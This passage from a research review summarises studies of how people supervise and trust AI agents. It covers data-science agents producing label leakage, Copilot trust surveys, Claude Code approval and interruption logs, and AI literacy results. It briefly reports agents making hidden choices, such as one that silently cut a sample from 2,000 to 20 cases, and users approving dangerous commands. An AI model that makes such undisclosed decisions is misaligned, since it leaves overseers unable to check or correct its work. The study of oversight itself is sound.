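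The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in, for example by counting people as likely to leave if their activity dropped sharply. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same figures that it then used to make predictions. The resulting model seemed about 90% accurate or better, but only because it was recovering a rule that the agent had written. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with leakage, and none of the 11 noticed.

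The researchers also scored how complete and how valid each person's work was.

| How people reviewed the agent's work | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked it over without probing | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked questions about it | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected it | 4 | 16% | 62% |

All four people in the last row were classed as experts based on how they rated their own data-science experience. Across all participants, those who kept more decisions for themselves tended to finish less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understand the result better (0.73). Two designers submitted complete work but scored zero on questions about what they had built.

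According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity averaged 51% among people with low understanding and 62% among those with high understanding, a difference that could be due to chance. Expertise gave little protection from leakage, the main mistake. It affected four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices who did.

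The time limit explains part of the trade-off between finishing and understanding, since participants who spent time checking had less time to build. The original hiring test allowed several days. Participants who built less also had less to explain, and the researchers marked questions about stages a participant never reached as not applicable. A participant could therefore score well on understanding partly because they built little.

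Participants may have missed some errors for reasons unrelated to the agent. When they later reviewed a flawed analysis without AI, none of them noticed that its text gave the wrong interpretation of a correlation of almost zero. Comparing a claim with the evidence for it seems to be hard even without an agent.

Trust in AI before the session correlated with confidence in the finished work (0.68) and satisfaction with using AI (0.53), but not with the work's completeness or validity. Participants rated their own trust, confidence and satisfaction, so a generally positive person would score high on all three. Still, the pattern matches experiments in which people trusted the AI more without making better decisions.

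Some participants checked the work in ways that could not reveal the problem. Two had the agent review its own output, and both finished everything without discovering the leakage. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes similar behaviour among people supervising an agent whose code contained a planted defect. One ran the available tests and assumed the code was correct when they passed. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, an important requirement. Both were checking, but only the second had thought about what could go wrong, which takes an understanding of the work that running tests doesn't provide.

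Agents' decisions can also be hard to follow. All 12 researchers who described their use of agents in *Atlas* (2026) had trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another became less willing to give agents long tasks because their decisions were hard to see. This reluctance may be well-calibrated caution, but the accounts are self-reported, and bad results could have caused it just as easily as a lack of transparency.

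### Students who learned how Copilot works

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego. In one lecture, the students spent about ten minutes learning how language models generate text. They also saw what GitHub Copilot could do, including some of its mistakes, and tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines using Copilot. They rated their agreement with the same six statements at three points.

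| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what Copilot will do next because they understand it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Prefers to use Copilot for their tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| Trusts Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Trusts Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

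Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average, but students' answers did not change significantly on either of the two direct questions about trust (the last two rows). The largest change was in how well students felt they understood Copilot. After the lecture, 35 students said their trust had risen, and about six of them cited a better understanding of how Copilot works as a reason. More cited learning about its features or seeing that it could take the whole program into account.

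The project had more mixed effects on trust. Afterwards, 39% said their trust had risen during the project and 37% that it had fallen. More than a third of all the students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer. One student had to find the right file alone after Copilot repeatedly failed to find it.

The study had no comparison group, and it can't separate the effect of the lesson on language models from that of the demonstrations and practice in the same lecture. Students may also have taken the instructor's decision to teach Copilot as an endorsement. The researchers did not test whether students could predict what Copilot would do or whether they accepted fewer of its mistakes. In the writing experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how an assistant worked knew more about it but did not catch more errors. These students may likewise have felt that they understood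 Copilot better without being better able to check its output.

### Logs of coding agents

Companies that run coding agents can observe far more people than researchers can watch in person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its agent Claude Code. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for users with ten sessions.

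Perhaps experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. If so, they may have learned where the agent tends to fail. But users who have turned off approvals can stop an unwanted action only by interrupting, while other users can refuse it. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so, as Anthropic points out, some people may just have adjusted the settings to suit themselves. Users unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

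A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests for actions but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the actions were probably safe, so approving nearly all of them could be sensible. Users may also find a plan easier to judge, because they can compare it with what they want, while judging a command takes technical knowledge. Or the plans may have contained more to object to.

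Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue explains this drop better than a lack of understanding, because people don't forget what a command does during a session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. That check is now the default for most individual and team subscribers, so later logs will contain less evidence of how users decide.

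Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring understanding. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated how expert each user seemed at the task, rather than at programming in general. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

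Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, while everyone else did so in 5% to 7%. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

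Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The ratings are a bigger problem. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the other way around, so a person may have looked like a novice because the session was going badly. Experts may also ask for more tests, which then count as evidence of success, but passing tests doesn't guarantee sound work. The notebooks with label leakage in Ma and colleagues' study looked finished, and a similar session could easily have counted as a success.

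In the logs, an expert's instruction set off about 12 actions and a novice's about five, which also seems to conflict with that study's finding that experts kept more control. But a precise instruction can set off a lot of work while leaving the important decisions to the user. Users in the logs made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Familiarity with the data may also matter. One data scientist told Ma and colleagues that in daily work they now read only the agent's summaries, but would start more manually with unfamiliar data.

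### A faulty risk score in child welfare

Some professionals use a decision aid daily on real cases, with more information than an experiment provides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screen calls about possible child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool showed them a risk score for each case, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

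This result is better than the one in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy. But it doesn't show that the workers understood the tool or recognised the fault. They also had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they may have responded to the facts of the case. Their knowledge of the work could have protected them from the fault even if they didn't know how the tool calculated its scores.

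### Confidence and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who use generative AI for knowledge work. Participants described 936 tasks they had used AI for and said whether they had thought critically while doing them, for example by checking the AI's output against other sources. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

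Both results fit the cost-benefit theory of reliance. People who expect the AI to be right see less point in checking its answers, while people who expect to recognise an error see more. Participants also said they found it hard to improve the AI's answers in fields they did not know well.

The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. People may be more confident in AI on tasks where it is reliable, which need less checking. Not checking could also keep people confident, because they would find few mistakes. Lee and colleagues add that a person who uses the AI's text unchanged may have thought carefully before keeping it. The survey measured users' confidence, which doesn't show whether they understand the system.

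### Two findings about AI literacy

Studies of AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do, seem to have opposite results. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with less objective knowledge of AI were usually more interested in having it complete tasks.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. People with less knowledge were more likely to feel awe when AI did something that seemed to require human qualities. The researchers report that the link depended on whether a task seemed to require such qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not explain it. But people who know more about AI probably differ in other ways. They may have more education, or be better at the tasks and therefore need less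 help.

The students in Shah and colleagues' course seem to be a counterexample, since their preference for Copilot grew after they learned about it. But their lecture also taught them what Copilot could do for them, which could easily outweigh any appeal it lost by seeming less magical.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of AI, then estimate their scores. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four questions, and those with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately. Taken alone, this study could suggest that knowledge of AI makes people overconfident, while the other could suggest that it makes them cautious.

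Both findings can be true because wanting to use AI and judging one's results with it are different things. Suppose Maya knows a lot about AI and seldom wants its help. When she uses it on 20 questions, she gets 13 right but thinks she got 17. Tom knows little about AI and uses it eagerly. He also gets 13 right but thinks he got 14. In a group of people like Maya and Tom, those who know more about AI would want to use it less and would overestimate their scores more.

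The two studies also measured literacy differently. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too, which alone could produce the second finding. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between tested and self-rated AI literacy. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own competence did not predict how they managed their use of AI in a science task, or how well they did. So it is unclear whether people who really know more about AI judge their results less accurately. Researchers could find out by giving the same people both kinds of literacy measure before they use an AI.

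### What developers say and what users do

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 programmers answered its question about when they trust AI.

| Trust in AI's output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
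| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a total of 87%, compared with 31% in 2025. The press release for the earlier survey was titled *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The 2026 total includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so much of the increase may come from the answer options rather than a change in opinion. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample of developers. Frequent users of the Stack Overflow website are more likely to see the survey.

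In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of respondents who used AI daily viewed it at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. People may come to like AI by using it, but those who like it are also more likely to use it daily. The summary contains no evidence that daily users understand AI better. Respondents mostly used AI to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy or run systems that customers rely on.

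The most common answer about trust, that people trust AI when they can verify it, agrees with the experiments in which explanations helped people when they made an answer easy to check. But people who say this don't necessarily verify what AI tells them. In the same survey, 93% considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, yet in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a source. The comparison is loose because those participants were not mainly programmers and had little at stake, but it is a reason not to infer people's habits from their stated preferences.

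Ma and colleagues asked participants before a session to rate how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, on a scale from one to five. The researchers then rated how involved participants actually were during the session. Novices were about one point less involved than they had said, while experts were on average about as involved as they had said. Participants had rated their usual work, so the gap may partly reflect an unfamiliar task.

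If novices generally overstate their involvement, people with little confidence in their own ability would be thinking critically even less often than they report in surveys like Lee and colleagues'. The true difference between them and more confident people would then be larger than Lee and colleagues' survey suggests.
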